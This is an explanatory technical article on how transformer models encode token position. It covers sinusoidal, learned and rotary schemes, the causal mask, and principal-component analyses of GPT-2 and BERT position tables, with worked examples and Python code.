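# How Positional Information Occupies the Dimensions of Transformer Embeddings

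## What it means for position to occupy dimensions

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each piece of the text, and revises those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now uses some version of it. The recurrent networks that came before it read a sentence one word at a time, so their computation followed the order of the words. A transformer processes all the words in parallel, so it needs another source of information about word order. In most transformers, that information ends up in the same vectors that represent what the words mean. Anyone interpreting the vectors then has to work out how much of each one, and which part, depends on the word's position.

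### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model takes a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, from a lookup table that covers the whole vocabulary, and each layer of the network then changes that vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each hidden state had 512 entries.

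Each layer reads the hidden states and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the resulting sum, which holds one vector per token, made up of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever enters the sum stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a position signal from the bottom of the network can survive to the top, but it has to share the space with everything else the layers write.

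A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's hidden state by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the key's number of dimensions, gives a score. The softmax function turns one query's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output for that token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Saying that one token attends strongly to another means only that the other token's value has a large weight in this sum.

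### Why attention needs help with order

Nothing in this recipe refers to position. For example, a "house boat" is a boat that people live in, and a "boat house" is a shed for boats. Suppose the vector for *house* is (1, 0) and the vector for *boat* is (0, 1), and a very simple head uses these vectors directly as queries, keys and values, without the scaling. The query of *boat* has a dot product of 1 with its own key and 0 with the key of *house*. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output for *boat* is (0.27, 0.73). This calculation is the same in both phrases, and so is the one for *house*, so both phrases produce the same pair of vectors.

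*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves the general result that self-attention is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input vectors reorders the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Reordering the inputs reorders the queries and keys, which permutes the rows and columns of the score matrix. Softmax preserves this permutation because it works row by row. Adding layers preserves the equivariance, because the feed-forward part applies the same function at every position.

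Removing position information severely harms encoders such as BERT, in which every token attends to every other. They become bag-of-words models without positional encoding, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder to fill in missing words and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned position vectors and 147.18 with no position information.

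Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In "house boat", *house* now attends only to itself and comes out as (1, 0), while *boat* still comes out as (0.27, 0.73). In "boat house", *boat* comes out as (0, 1) and *house* as (0.73, 0.27). The two phrases now have different vectors, although the input still contains no information about position.

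### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

"Dimension" can mean several things in this literature, so claims about position are easy to misread. A coordinate is one entry of a vector, such as entry 308 of 768. A direction is any unit vector, and it usually combines many coordinates. The dot product of a hidden state with a direction measures how far the state extends along that direction. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. For example, a plane contains all weighted sums of two directions.

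Two coordinates are enough to show why the difference matters. Suppose a model stores a token's position *t* along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and one feature of its content, *c*, along the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first:

$$h = t\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + c\,(0.8,\ -0.6)$$

A token at position 5 with a content value of 2 has the hidden state (4.6, 2.8). A token at position 1 with a content value of 5 has the hidden state (4.6, −2.2). The tokens are four positions apart but have the same first coordinate, because both coordinates mix position with content. The dot product of each hidden state with (0.6, 0.8) gives the token's exact position, which is 5 for the first token and 1 for the second.

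Position here occupies a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has a component along both coordinates. The first coordinate holds 36% of the position variance and the second holds 64%, the squares of 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the second coordinate to zero would remove only part of the position signal and would also damage the content. Subtracting the part of *h* that lies along (0.6, 0.8) would remove all of the position signal and leave the content unchanged. With 768 coordinates, a single direction can likewise put a small trace of position in every coordinate, so an analyst who inspected them one at a time might wrongly conclude that position occupies all 768 dimensions.

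Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect such mixtures. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through arbitrary linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. By this argument, nothing in the architecture makes entry 308 special. The argument sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step in each layer. Particular coordinates may also still stand out in a trained model, which can only be determined by measurement.

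Representing position often takes more than one direction. If the position signal follows a circle, almost every value along a single direction matches two points on the circle, and it takes two directions to tell them apart. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found smooth curves, often spirals, in several trained models, so position usually occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space!*, built an encoder that fixes this subspace in advance, reserving 48 of its 768 coordinates for absolute position and the other 720 for meaning. A list of coordinates can therefore describe where position is represented in that encoder, but ordinary transformers have no such partition.

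### What the tools measure

To find the position component for position 50, Song and Zhong average the hidden states at that position across many different texts and subtract the mean over all texts and positions. This component is the part that depends on position alone, because the words differ from text to text and their effects largely cancel. Subtracting the overall mean and the position component from an individual hidden state leaves its content component. How well the words' effects cancel depends on the sample. If every text opens with a headline, the average for the first few positions will contain some information about headlines.

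Explained variance is the share of a set of vectors' total variance that lies along a given direction or within a given subspace. The total variance is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. Principal components are the orthogonal directions along which the vectors vary most, in descending order. In the example above, let *t* run from 0 to 9 and let *c* be 2 or −2 equally often at every position. The variance is 8.25 along the position direction and 4 along the content direction, so position is the first principal component, with 67% of the total. If *c* is 4 or −4 instead, content becomes the first principal component, with 66%, although the variance along the position direction is still 8.25.

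Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, regardless of what they represent, so the result depends heavily on which vectors are analyzed. In the encoder of Lequeu and colleagues, two components explain 94.1% of the variance in the table of position vectors, compared with 23.4% in a model that adds learned position vectors to the token embeddings in the usual way. Both percentages are for position vectors alone, so they don't measure how much of a hidden state position takes up.

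A probe is a simple model that an analyst trains to predict a property from a network's hidden states while the network stays fixed. A linear probe predicts position as a weighted sum of coordinates plus a constant. If it succeeds on texts outside its training data, position is available along some direction, though the network may not use that direction. The probe's weights also need not point in the direction in which position moves the vectors. Suppose content varies along (1, 0) and position along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions overlap. A probe with weights (0, 1.25) recovers position perfectly because it ignores the first coordinate, the only one that content affects, even though each step through the text moves both coordinates.

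Many published position probes are not linear. Haviv and colleagues used a two-layer network. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, used a four-layer network, which they trained on the digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4 so that it could not succeed by memorising tokens. Nonlinear probes can show that position is present in a hidden state, but they cannot show that it lies along a direction. A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, is a network that needs no labels. It rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the analyst must then decide what each direction means.

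### How position gets in

In the original method, the model's input at position *t* is the token's embedding plus a vector for that position. The vectors come from a table with one entry per position, each as long as a token embedding. Vaswani and colleagues used sinusoidal vectors, whose coordinates are sines and cosines of the position with fixed wavelengths (the number of tokens after which each wave repeats). They also tried a learned table, trained like the model's other weights, and got nearly identical results. GPT-3 has a learned table. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that such a table has no vector for positions beyond the length it was made for. With either kind of table, position is in the residual stream from the start, and an analyst can study the table without running text through the model.

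Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates queries and keys instead of adding anything to the residual stream. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, called frequency pairs, and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Fast pairs turn a long way from one token to the next, while slow pairs hardly turn at all. When a query at position 12 is compared with a key at position 9, the two rotations mostly cancel, leaving a rotation that depends only on the distance of 3. Position therefore occupies coordinates of the queries and keys in every head that uses RoPE, but only while the head computes its scores. Some other relative schemes, such as ALiBi and the bias in Google's T5 model, add a number that depends on distance directly to the score, so they occupy no coordinates of the query or key.

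Positional information can enter a model through the causal mask, although nobody designed the mask for that purpose. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that attention under the mask is no longer permutation equivariant. Haviv and colleagues tested a causal language model with 1.3 billion parameters and no positional encoding. It reached a perplexity of 13.10 on the Pile, a large collection of English text, compared with 13.05 for the same design with learned position vectors. They conjecture that the mask lets the network count the tokens before each one.

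An attention head could count positions by spreading its attention evenly over all the tokens it can reach, if the special token at the start of the text has a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0. The head's output is then 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 1/50 at the fiftieth. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a single layer is enough to write absolute position into the hidden state. Neighbouring positions get harder to separate as the fractions shrink, which would fit another observation by Haviv and colleagues, that their probe was accurate near the start of a sequence and less precise further on.

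Even an untrained network has some positional information. Zuo and colleagues measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens has the hidden state more similar to the current token's. In most of their configurations, the rate was about 50% in the token embeddings, which is chance, and above 80% after one layer of causal attention, with both trained and random weights. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), a probe could read position from a frozen random network whose inputs were random vectors, and it did better when the network had more layers. Averaging over texts can miss the similarity between neighbouring tokens. They are similar because attention averages nearly the same words for both, but those words change with every text, so the similarity may contribute little to the position component.

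Many models combine routes, and this has led to an apparent contradiction in the literature. Lequeu and colleagues write that relative encodings, including rotary encoding, leave no lasting trace of position in hidden states. This fairly describes the rotation itself, and the models they trained were encoders without a causal mask. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which combine rotary encoding with a causal mask. Attention in these models does depend on absolute position, which they trace partly to the mask and partly to the residual stream. The hidden states of such models therefore need to be checked for positional information, even though the rotation is never applied to them.

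| Route | Look first at | What to examine there |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added at the input (sinusoidal or learned) | Input matrix | Wavelengths of a sinusoidal table; principal components of a learned one |
| Rotation inside attention (rotary) | Query and key pairs | How fast each frequency pair turns, and how large the queries and keys are in it |
| Causal mask | Hidden states at later layers | Position component from the first attention layer onwards, with probes for what averaging misses |

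## Reading the frequency layout of a sinusoidal encoding

A sinusoidal encoding is the easiest kind to analyse, because a formula fixes every position vector before training starts. Vaswani and colleagues give position *t* a vector $p_t$ with *d* coordinates and fill it in pairs:

$$p_t[2i] = \sin\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad p_t[2i+1] = \cos\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

Here *i* numbers the pairs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1. The two coordinates of a pair share one angle, which grows by $\omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$ radians with each token. Sine and cosine repeat once the angle has grown by 2π, so the wavelength of pair *i*, in tokens, is

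$$\lambda_i = \frac{2\pi}{\omega_i} = 2\pi \cdot 10000^{2i/d}$$

With *d* = 8 there are four sine-cosine pairs, and their angles grow by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The vector for position 3 is (0.141, −0.990, 0.296, 0.955, 0.030, 1.000, 0.003, 1.000), and the vector for position 4 is (−0.757, −0.654, 0.389, 0.921, 0.040, 0.999, 0.004, 1.000). One step changes the first two entries a great deal and the last two hardly at all. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares this with counting in binary, where the last digit flips at every step and the digits to its left flip less and less often, though the sinusoidal entries change smoothly instead of flipping.

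### Fast pairs, slopes and offsets

The base model of 2017 had *d* = 512, which gives 256 pairs. Each wavelength is about 3.7% longer than the one before it. Over a sequence of 512 tokens, the pairs behave very differently:

| Pair | Coordinates | Wavelength (tokens) | Cycles in 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 6.3 | 81 |
| 64 | 128 and 129 | 63 | 8.1 |
| 128 | 256 and 257 | 628 | 0.81 |
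| 192 | 384 and 385 | 6,283 | 0.081 |
| 255 | 510 and 511 | about 60,600 | 0.008 |

A pair completes a full cycle only if its wavelength is 512 tokens or less. Solving $2\pi \cdot 10000^{i/256} \le 512$ gives *i* ≤ 122.3, so 123 of the 256 pairs (0 to 122) qualify.

The other 133 pairs change but don't oscillate within the sequence. In pair 192, the sine rises almost linearly from 0 to 0.49 while the cosine falls from 1 to 0.87. This pair unambiguously separates the start of the text from the end, which pair 0 cannot do because its values nearly repeat about every six tokens. In pair 255, the sine only reaches 0.053 and the cosine never drops below 0.998, so the encoding in effect adds the constant (0, 1) to those two coordinates at every position. Whether a pair oscillates, changes steadily or stays nearly constant therefore depends on the length of the text as well as the pair's number.

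The offsets are conspicuous in short sequences. In *Improving Position Encoding of Transformers for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Foumani, Tan and colleagues (2023) plotted the vectors for positions 1 and 30 of a 30-step series with *d* = 128, and almost half of the entries were the same in both. They regard this as wasted space, so they multiply every frequency by *d* divided by the series length, which speeds up the waves when the series length is less than *d*. In a single-layer transformer tested on 30 time-series datasets, the rescaled encoding was significantly more accurate than the original, so the layout can affect performance as well as interpretation. The benefit may not carry over to language models, which usually process much longer sequences.

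The bias towards slow waves comes from the geometric spacing of the wavelengths. In the 512-coordinate table, frequencies run from 1 down to about 0.0001 radians per token, and half the pairs have a frequency of 0.01 or less. *Improving Transformers using Faithful Positional Encoding* (2024) describes the original encoding as strongly low-pass for this reason, and contrasts it with a discrete Fourier transform, which spaces its frequencies evenly.

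Before reading frequencies off coordinate numbers, an analyst should check how the code orders the sines and cosines. The formula puts each sine next to its cosine, but some implementations put all the sines in the first half of the vector and all the cosines in the second. In a 128-coordinate model that splits them this way, coordinate 1 is the sine of pair 1 and coordinate 65 is its cosine, so treating coordinates 0 and 1 as a pair would combine two different frequencies.

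### What a shift does

Moving *k* tokens along the text adds $k\omega_i$ to the angle of pair *i*, whatever the starting position. The angle-addition formulas turn this into a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega_i(t+k) \\ \cos \omega_i(t+k) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos k\omega_i & \sin k\omega_i \\ -\sin k\omega_i & \cos k\omega_i \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega_i t \\ \cos \omega_i t \end{pmatrix}$$

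The matrix is a rotation that does not depend on *t*. A shift of three tokens turns pair 0 by 172 degrees, pair 64 by 17 degrees and pair 255 by about 0.02 degrees anywhere in the text. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) uses the same identity to explain why the encoding needs both sine and cosine. The sine of a shifted angle depends on the cosine of the original one, so no fixed linear map could shift a table of sines alone. For the whole vector, *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) places the small rotations along the diagonal of one large matrix, so the pairs never mix.

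Distances between position vectors follow from the same fact. Within a pair, sin *a* sin *b* + cos *a* cos *b* = cos(*a* − *b*), so the dot product of two position vectors is

$$p_t \cdot p_{t+k} = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} \cos(k\omega_i)$$

The sum depends only on the distance *k*. When *k* = 0, every cosine equals 1, so every position vector has the same squared length, *d*/2. For *d* = 512, the length is 16. The dot product is then 256 for a vector with itself, about 249 for neighbours, 174 at a distance of 10 and 112 at a distance of 100. It stays well above zero across the sequence because the slowest pairs each contribute almost 1 at any distance within the text.

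*TENER* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2019) proves the distance property and points out two limits to it. The dot product is the same for *k* and −*k*, so it cannot distinguish the token three places back from the token three places ahead. It also falls unevenly as distance grows, with small rises. In the comparison by Foumani and colleagues, these rises were noticeable at 64 and 128 coordinates, while the curve for 512 fell steadily.

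These are properties of the table, but attention compares the vectors only after the query and key matrices have transformed them. When Yan and colleagues put random matrices between two position vectors, the dependence on distance lost any clear pattern. Trained matrices can do better. If a head's query and key matrices together apply the rotation for a three-token shift, its position score is highest for the token three places back, and the score can distinguish earlier tokens from later ones again. Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula hoping for something like this. But each of their heads has queries and keys of only 64 coordinates, so a single head could apply the rotation exactly to at most 32 of the 256 pairs.

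### Counting directions with principal components

All 512 coordinates of the table hold position, but the vectors vary appreciably along far fewer directions because many of the waves are nearly copies of one another. Pairs 200 and 201 drift apart by less than one degree over 512 tokens, so their sines trace almost the same curve, and so do their cosines. Slow pairs like these can therefore share directions. Pairs 0 and 1 also have similar wavelengths, but they turn so quickly that they end up almost three full cycles apart, so fast pairs like these require separate directions.

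Principal component analysis merges the shared curves. This Python code builds the table and prints the cumulative share of variance:

```python
import numpy as np

n, d = 512, 512
t = np.arange(n)[:, None]
w = 10000.0 ** (-np.arange(0, d, 2) / d)

P = np.zeros((n, d))
P[:, 0::2] = np.sin(t * w)
P[:, 1::2] = np.cos(t * w)

s = np.linalg.svd(P - P.mean(axis=0), compute_uv=False) ** 2
print(np.cumsum(s) / s.sum())
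```

By a rough calculation from the formula, the first component holds about 15% of the variance, the first dozen hold half, and fewer than 100 hold 90%. These figures depend on subtracting the mean, because about 42% of the squared length of the position vectors comes from an offset shared by all 512, mostly from the slow cosines. Without the subtraction, that offset would dominate the first component and look like a strong position signal, even though it is the same at every position.

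Position need not require as many directions as this table uses. In *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, Cirrincione (2026) measures how well the distances between position vectors match the differences between the words that tend to occur at those positions. On a synthetic corpus with 32 positions, a table confined to three directions had 99.8% less mismatch than a sinusoidal table with 128 coordinates. The paper also derives that sinusoidal vectors are close to optimal when word statistics change smoothly along a text, so the synthetic result shows how far the sinusoidal formula can be from the best fit for a particular corpus. Cirrincione stresses that a better fit need not improve a model's accuracy.

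The first principal component of the table is roughly half a cosine wave over the length of the text, and the second is roughly a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. Many smooth sequences produce an arch, however, so the shape alone doesn't show that the data contains waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that each principal component followed a cosine, even though a random walk contains no waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe the same problem in recordings of brain activity, where smoothness alone can make principal components oscillate. The waves in a sinusoidal table are known to be real because the formula defines them, but a curved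 plot of hidden states needs support from another measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) takes this approach with training trajectories, and interprets a turning point in the plot only because a separate measure of the model's loss shows the same trend.

### The Double Helix study

*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) traces a sinusoidal signal through a trained network that translates Portuguese into English. The network has 128-dimensional hidden states, eight attention heads, and four layers each in the encoder and decoder. Lu and Guo trained it on about 52,000 sentence pairs, starting from Google's example code.

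They first applied principal component analysis to the position vectors for the first 80 positions. The first two components formed an arch, and the variance was spread across many components. They then ran 1,000 randomly chosen sentences through the encoder and averaged the hidden states at each position to isolate the positional part. Three components dominated these averages, and the positions traced a helix through them. In the decoder, the second layer also contained a three-dimensional helix, but the final output formed an arch again.

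Lu and Guo conclude that position fills all 128 dimensions at the input but only three after the encoder, which leaves 125 for meaning. This compares coordinates at the input with principal components after the encoder, and each principal component can involve every coordinate. The input uses all 128 coordinates, but 80 vectors with their mean removed can span at most 79 directions, and only 18 of the 64 pairs complete a cycle in 80 tokens. Counted in principal components at both stages, the signal went from being spread over many directions to being concentrated in a few, which is a substantial change but smaller than a drop from 128 to 3. The analysis also does not establish that content stays out of those three directions, because averaging had already removed most of the content.

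The helix is weaker evidence than the concentration of variance in a few components, and both need a baseline. The first three principal components of a long random walk hold about 83% of its variance, and the walk's projections onto them are cosine-shaped, together tracing a twisted curve in three dimensions. Comparing the averaged hidden states with smooth random paths of the same length would show how much of the result comes from smoothness alone.

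The averages are also noisier at later positions, because fewer sentences are that long. They probably still reflect wording to some extent, since sentences tend to start with certain kinds of words.

In another experiment, Lu and Guo multiplied the token embeddings by a weight before adding the position vectors, and the loss was lowest at a weight of 0.3. They infer that position operates on a larger scale than meaning. But training can also rescale the embeddings without such a weight, so the best value may partly reflect their initial scale.

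These results all come from one small translation model and short sentences, so they cannot show what happens in a model with thousands of coordinates, a context of many thousands of tokens, or a causal mask that supplies its own position information. Evidence from larger models broadly supports the finding. When Song and Zhong compared the 2017 table with position components from trained models, the trained components were smoother, had more of their strength in low frequencies, and fell off more sharply after the first few directions. They also had wave-like patterns, even in models that learned their position vectors without a sine formula.

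## Measuring the subspace that learned position embeddings use

A learned position table isn't computed from a formula, so an analyst has to work out its layout from the trained weights. The usual example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version uses embeddings with 768 coordinates and reads up to 1,024 tokens, so its position table has 1,024 rows and 768 columns.

GPT-2 and BERT are now outdated as text models. Wennberg and Henter (2024) note in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* that many recent language models use rotary encoding, and Gibson (2025) writes in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that modern models do not add position vectors at all. Image models are the main exception. Wennberg and Henter name the Vision Transformer and BEiT, which add a learned vector for each image patch.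 Some research encoders also still learn position vectors, including those that Lequeu and colleagues trained in 2026. The procedure below works for any model that stores one trained vector per position.

### The procedure and its choices

The analysis needs only the weights, so no text has to go through the model. This Python code loads GPT-2 small, finds the principal components of the position matrix and compares them with the token embeddings:

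```python
import numpy as np
from transformers import GPT2Model

model = GPT2Model.from_pretrained("gpt2")
P = model.wpe.weight.detach().numpy()   # positions: 1024 x 768
E = model.wte.weight.detach().numpy()   # tokens:   50257 x 768

X = P[1:-1]                             # drop first and last rows
X = X - X.mean(axis=0)                  # centre
U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
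print(np.cumsum(s**2)[:10] / np.sum(s**2))

scores = X @ Vt[:6].T                   # plot against position

k = 30
W = np.linalg.svd(E - E.mean(axis=0), full_matrices=False)[2]
overlap = ((W @ Vt[:k].T) ** 2).sum(axis=1)
```

The singular value decomposition factors the centred matrix as $X = USV^\top$. The rows of `Vt` are the principal components, and component *j* accounts for a share $s_j^2 / \sum_m s_m^2$ of the variance. The columns of `scores` give each position's coordinate along the first six components. The last line computes the fraction of each token-embedding principal component's squared length that lies in the span of the first 30 position components.

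Without centring, the first component can mostly reflect an offset that all the rows share, as in the sinusoidal table. But if a coordinate has the same large value in every row, centring removes that value from the analysis, although the model still adds it to every hidden state. Several well-known results about BERT and RoBERTa concern values of this kind.

The first and last rows often differ sharply from the rest. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that the entries of GPT-2's first row have an exceptionally high variance and those of the last row an exceptionally low one. They suggest that the model uses the first token as an attention sink, a token that absorbs attention a head does not need elsewhere. The last row is probably undertrained, because GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token. One unusual row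 can noticeably distort the components. A row ten times as far from the mean as each of the other 1,023 would contribute about 9% of the total variance.

In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, leaving out the first 100 positions substantially raises the share of variance in the first three components, because the early rows lie partly along other directions. But an 80-token prompt uses only those early rows, so an analyst who studies short texts should run the decomposition on the positions those texts occupy, even if the plot is less tidy.

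The number of components to keep depends on the purpose. A threshold such as 90% of the variance is convenient, but an attention head may still use a direction with little variance. One useful check is to rebuild the matrix of dot products between all pairs of position vectors from the leading components alone. Wennberg and Henter did this for one ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT), and only a few components were enough to reproduce the main pattern, in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above it.

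### The GPT-2 helix

Three components hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position matrix when the first row is left out. Plotted along these components, the rows form a helix, so each position has an angle around the axis and a distance along it. Of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained separately by a Stanford group, eight show a clear helix. The exception is GPT-2 XL, the largest, whose curve only loosely resembles one. The Stanford helices have more turns and are less smooth, and three components hold less of their variance.

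A long random walk comes close to a share of 90%, so that figure is less striking than it sounds. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes how to recognise the false waves that principal component analysis produces from smooth data. In false waves, each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more of the variance. A real rotation should instead produce two components with the same frequency, like a sine and its cosine.

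Cosine similarity provides a check that does not involve principal components. The similarity between two rows of the GPT-2 matrix falls as their positions get farther apart, then rises and falls periodically. Points in a high-dimensional random walk keep getting farther apart, so the periodic rises in similarity are good evidence that GPT-2's position vectors move in loops.

Fitting a curve is a further test. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studies character counts rather than token positions, but its definition of an ideal helix carries over directly. For a value *v* and a period *T*, the target point is

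$$u_v = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \frac{v}{T}\right)$$

and the fit can be scored by the share of variance it explains. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) adds a held-out check. It fits a helix to a model's representations of numbers that do not end in 3, then projects 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each number landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. For positions, an analyst would do better to hold out long blocks of rows, because any smooth curve will place a single missing row between its neighbours.

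The position pattern also extends beyond the first three components. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plotted GPT-2's hidden states, averaged over texts and layers, along every pair of the first six components. Position formed a clear pattern in all 15 plots. The helix captures most of the variance, but projecting out only three directions would leave some of the position signal.

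### Overlap with the token embeddings

Adding a position vector to a token vector could easily make different token-position pairs hard to distinguish. For example, the sum for *cat* at position 3 might be close to the sum for *apple* at position 6. If position and token vectors used perpendicular subspaces, the model could separate them exactly, and adding them would work as well as concatenating them.

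In GPT-2 small they come close to this. About 30 directions capture the position matrix very well, while the token embeddings spread over many more. Most of the overlap between those 30 directions and the token embeddings falls on the token components with the least variance. The 768 token components together span the whole space, so their overlaps with the position directions always add up to 30. A random subspace would spread that total roughly evenly, with about 30/768, or 0.04, on each component.

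The separation is only approximate. The overlap also has a small bump at the strongest token components, and this bump has no established explanation. If neither matrix is centred, a shared offset would produce such a bump, so it is worth checking whether it remains after centring.

Gibson uses a simpler measure, the largest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position vector. It is 0.15, and the token is a "glitch" token, one of the odd vocabulary entries that models handle badly. Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the largest cosine between one position vector and 50,257 random vectors would also be about 0.15. A low cosine therefore does not establish that training pushed the two sets apart. Comparing the subspaces is more informative because it accounts for the directions in which each set varies.

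Gibson also gives a reason why the lengths of the position vectors might matter. Layer normalisation divides the sum of a token vector *e* and a position vector *p* by its length (after some constants have been absorbed into other weights). When the two are perpendicular, that length is

$$|e + p| = \sqrt{|e|^2 + |p|^2}$$

If |*p*| is the same at every position, the divisor depends only on the token, and moving a word does not rescale its content. Gibson found only moderate variation in |*p*| after the first 100 positions in three sizes of GPT-2. Treating |*p*| as constant is less reliable near the start of a text.

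The layout is also unusually easy to see in individual coordinates. The leading position directions in GPT-2 small have most of their weight on roughly 40 of the 768 coordinates, and the token embeddings make little use of those 40. The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues gives no reason to expect this, and its cause is unknown. A list of these coordinates could approximate the position subspace fairly well, but this may not work in other models.

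The first layer's weights reflect the same division. The query and key matrices align with the strongest position directions, so attention can use those directions. The first feed-forward matrix is sensitive to the main token directions and largely insensitive to the position ones. All of these comparisons concern the network's input, and later layers change the position signal by adding to it.

### Twelve encoders compared

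Wennberg and Henter applied principal component analysis to four versions of BERT and eight of ALBERT, taking position and word embeddings separately. Half of the position variance lay in the first 4 to 10 components, whereas half of the word variance needed between 27 and 238. A selection of their results:

| Table | Position variance in top 3 | Position variance in top 10 | Components for half of position variance | Components for half of word variance |
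|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, 128 coordinates | 28% | 52% | 10 | n/a |
| ALBERT base v2 | 44% | 100% | 4 | 39 |
| ALBERT xxlarge v2 | 29% | 72% | 6 | 39 |
| BERT base uncased | 25% | 62% | 8 | 185 |
| BERT large uncased | 23% | 53% | 10 | 238 |

Three components explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2's learned position table, but this is not typical of learned tables. In BERT base, three components explain only 25% of the variance, and ten leave more than a third unexplained.

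Percentages can exaggerate the difference between learned and sinusoidal tables. Wennberg and Henter report that BERT large needs 2.0% of its components to explain half the variance, while the sinusoidal table needs 7.8%. Both need ten components, so by that count BERT large's table is no more compact. The percentages differ because the BERT large analysis has 512 components and the sinusoidal analysis has 128.

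The shapes of the leading components are more distinctive than the component counts. In all the models plotted, these components were smooth waves that came in pairs with similar frequencies. For ALBERT base v2, the strongest frequencies completed 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles over the 512 positions. Smoothness alone would not normally produce both matched pairs and such widely spaced frequencies, so the waves are probably not just an artifact of it. However, the leading components are not always low-frequency waves. High-frequency signals dominated them in the 2026 baseline of Lequeu and colleagues, which adds learned vectors in the usual way.

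The first and last position rows need careful interpretation. In ALBERT base v2, the first two components of the position embeddings trace almost a full circle, but the first and last positions fall outside it. Those positions always hold the tokens CLS and SEP, and the model receives only the sum of the token and position vectors. Adding any vector to the first position row and subtracting it from the CLS embedding would leave that sum unchanged, so the training data cannot determine how much of the sum comes from position.

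The number of principal components measures how many straight directions a curve spans, so it can be larger than the dimension of the curve itself. A helix needs three components, although a single number locates each point along it. Wennberg and Henter therefore treat their counts as upper bounds on the dimension of the position curve. The number of components is still the relevant count for removing position with a linear projection.

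### What attention uses

Kamoda and colleagues asked how GPT-2's first attention layer uses the table. They expanded the score between a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* into six terms, two of which involve position alone:

$$\frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are position vectors, *W* combines the head's query and key matrices, *b* comes from the bias added to the query, and each σ is the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by. The second term rises almost steadily with *j*, and the causal mask hides later tokens, so the term is always largest for a recent token. The first term follows a wave that is also higher at nearby positions.

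Kamoda and colleagues describe these as a linear and a sinusoidal component of the position embeddings. Both are parts of an attention score, not principal components, so they should not be equated with the axis and the circle of the helix. A helix could still produce both. When the two terms are added, softmax almost entirely suppresses the sinusoidal one, which leaves a preference for nearby tokens.

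They compared this prediction with the model's attention on web text at position 500. One head matched it closely, but another attended mainly to the current token because the term that compares token embeddings outweighed the position terms. The linear term also depends on a query bias, which newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack.

Removing the fine detail tests its importance more directly. Averaging the rows of the position matrix in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring tokens identical position vectors, but GPT-2 small behaves almost as before. When prompted to repeat a string that contains "apple orange", it still gives the right first word a probability above 99%, and it also gets the order right when the words are swapped. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100 rows.

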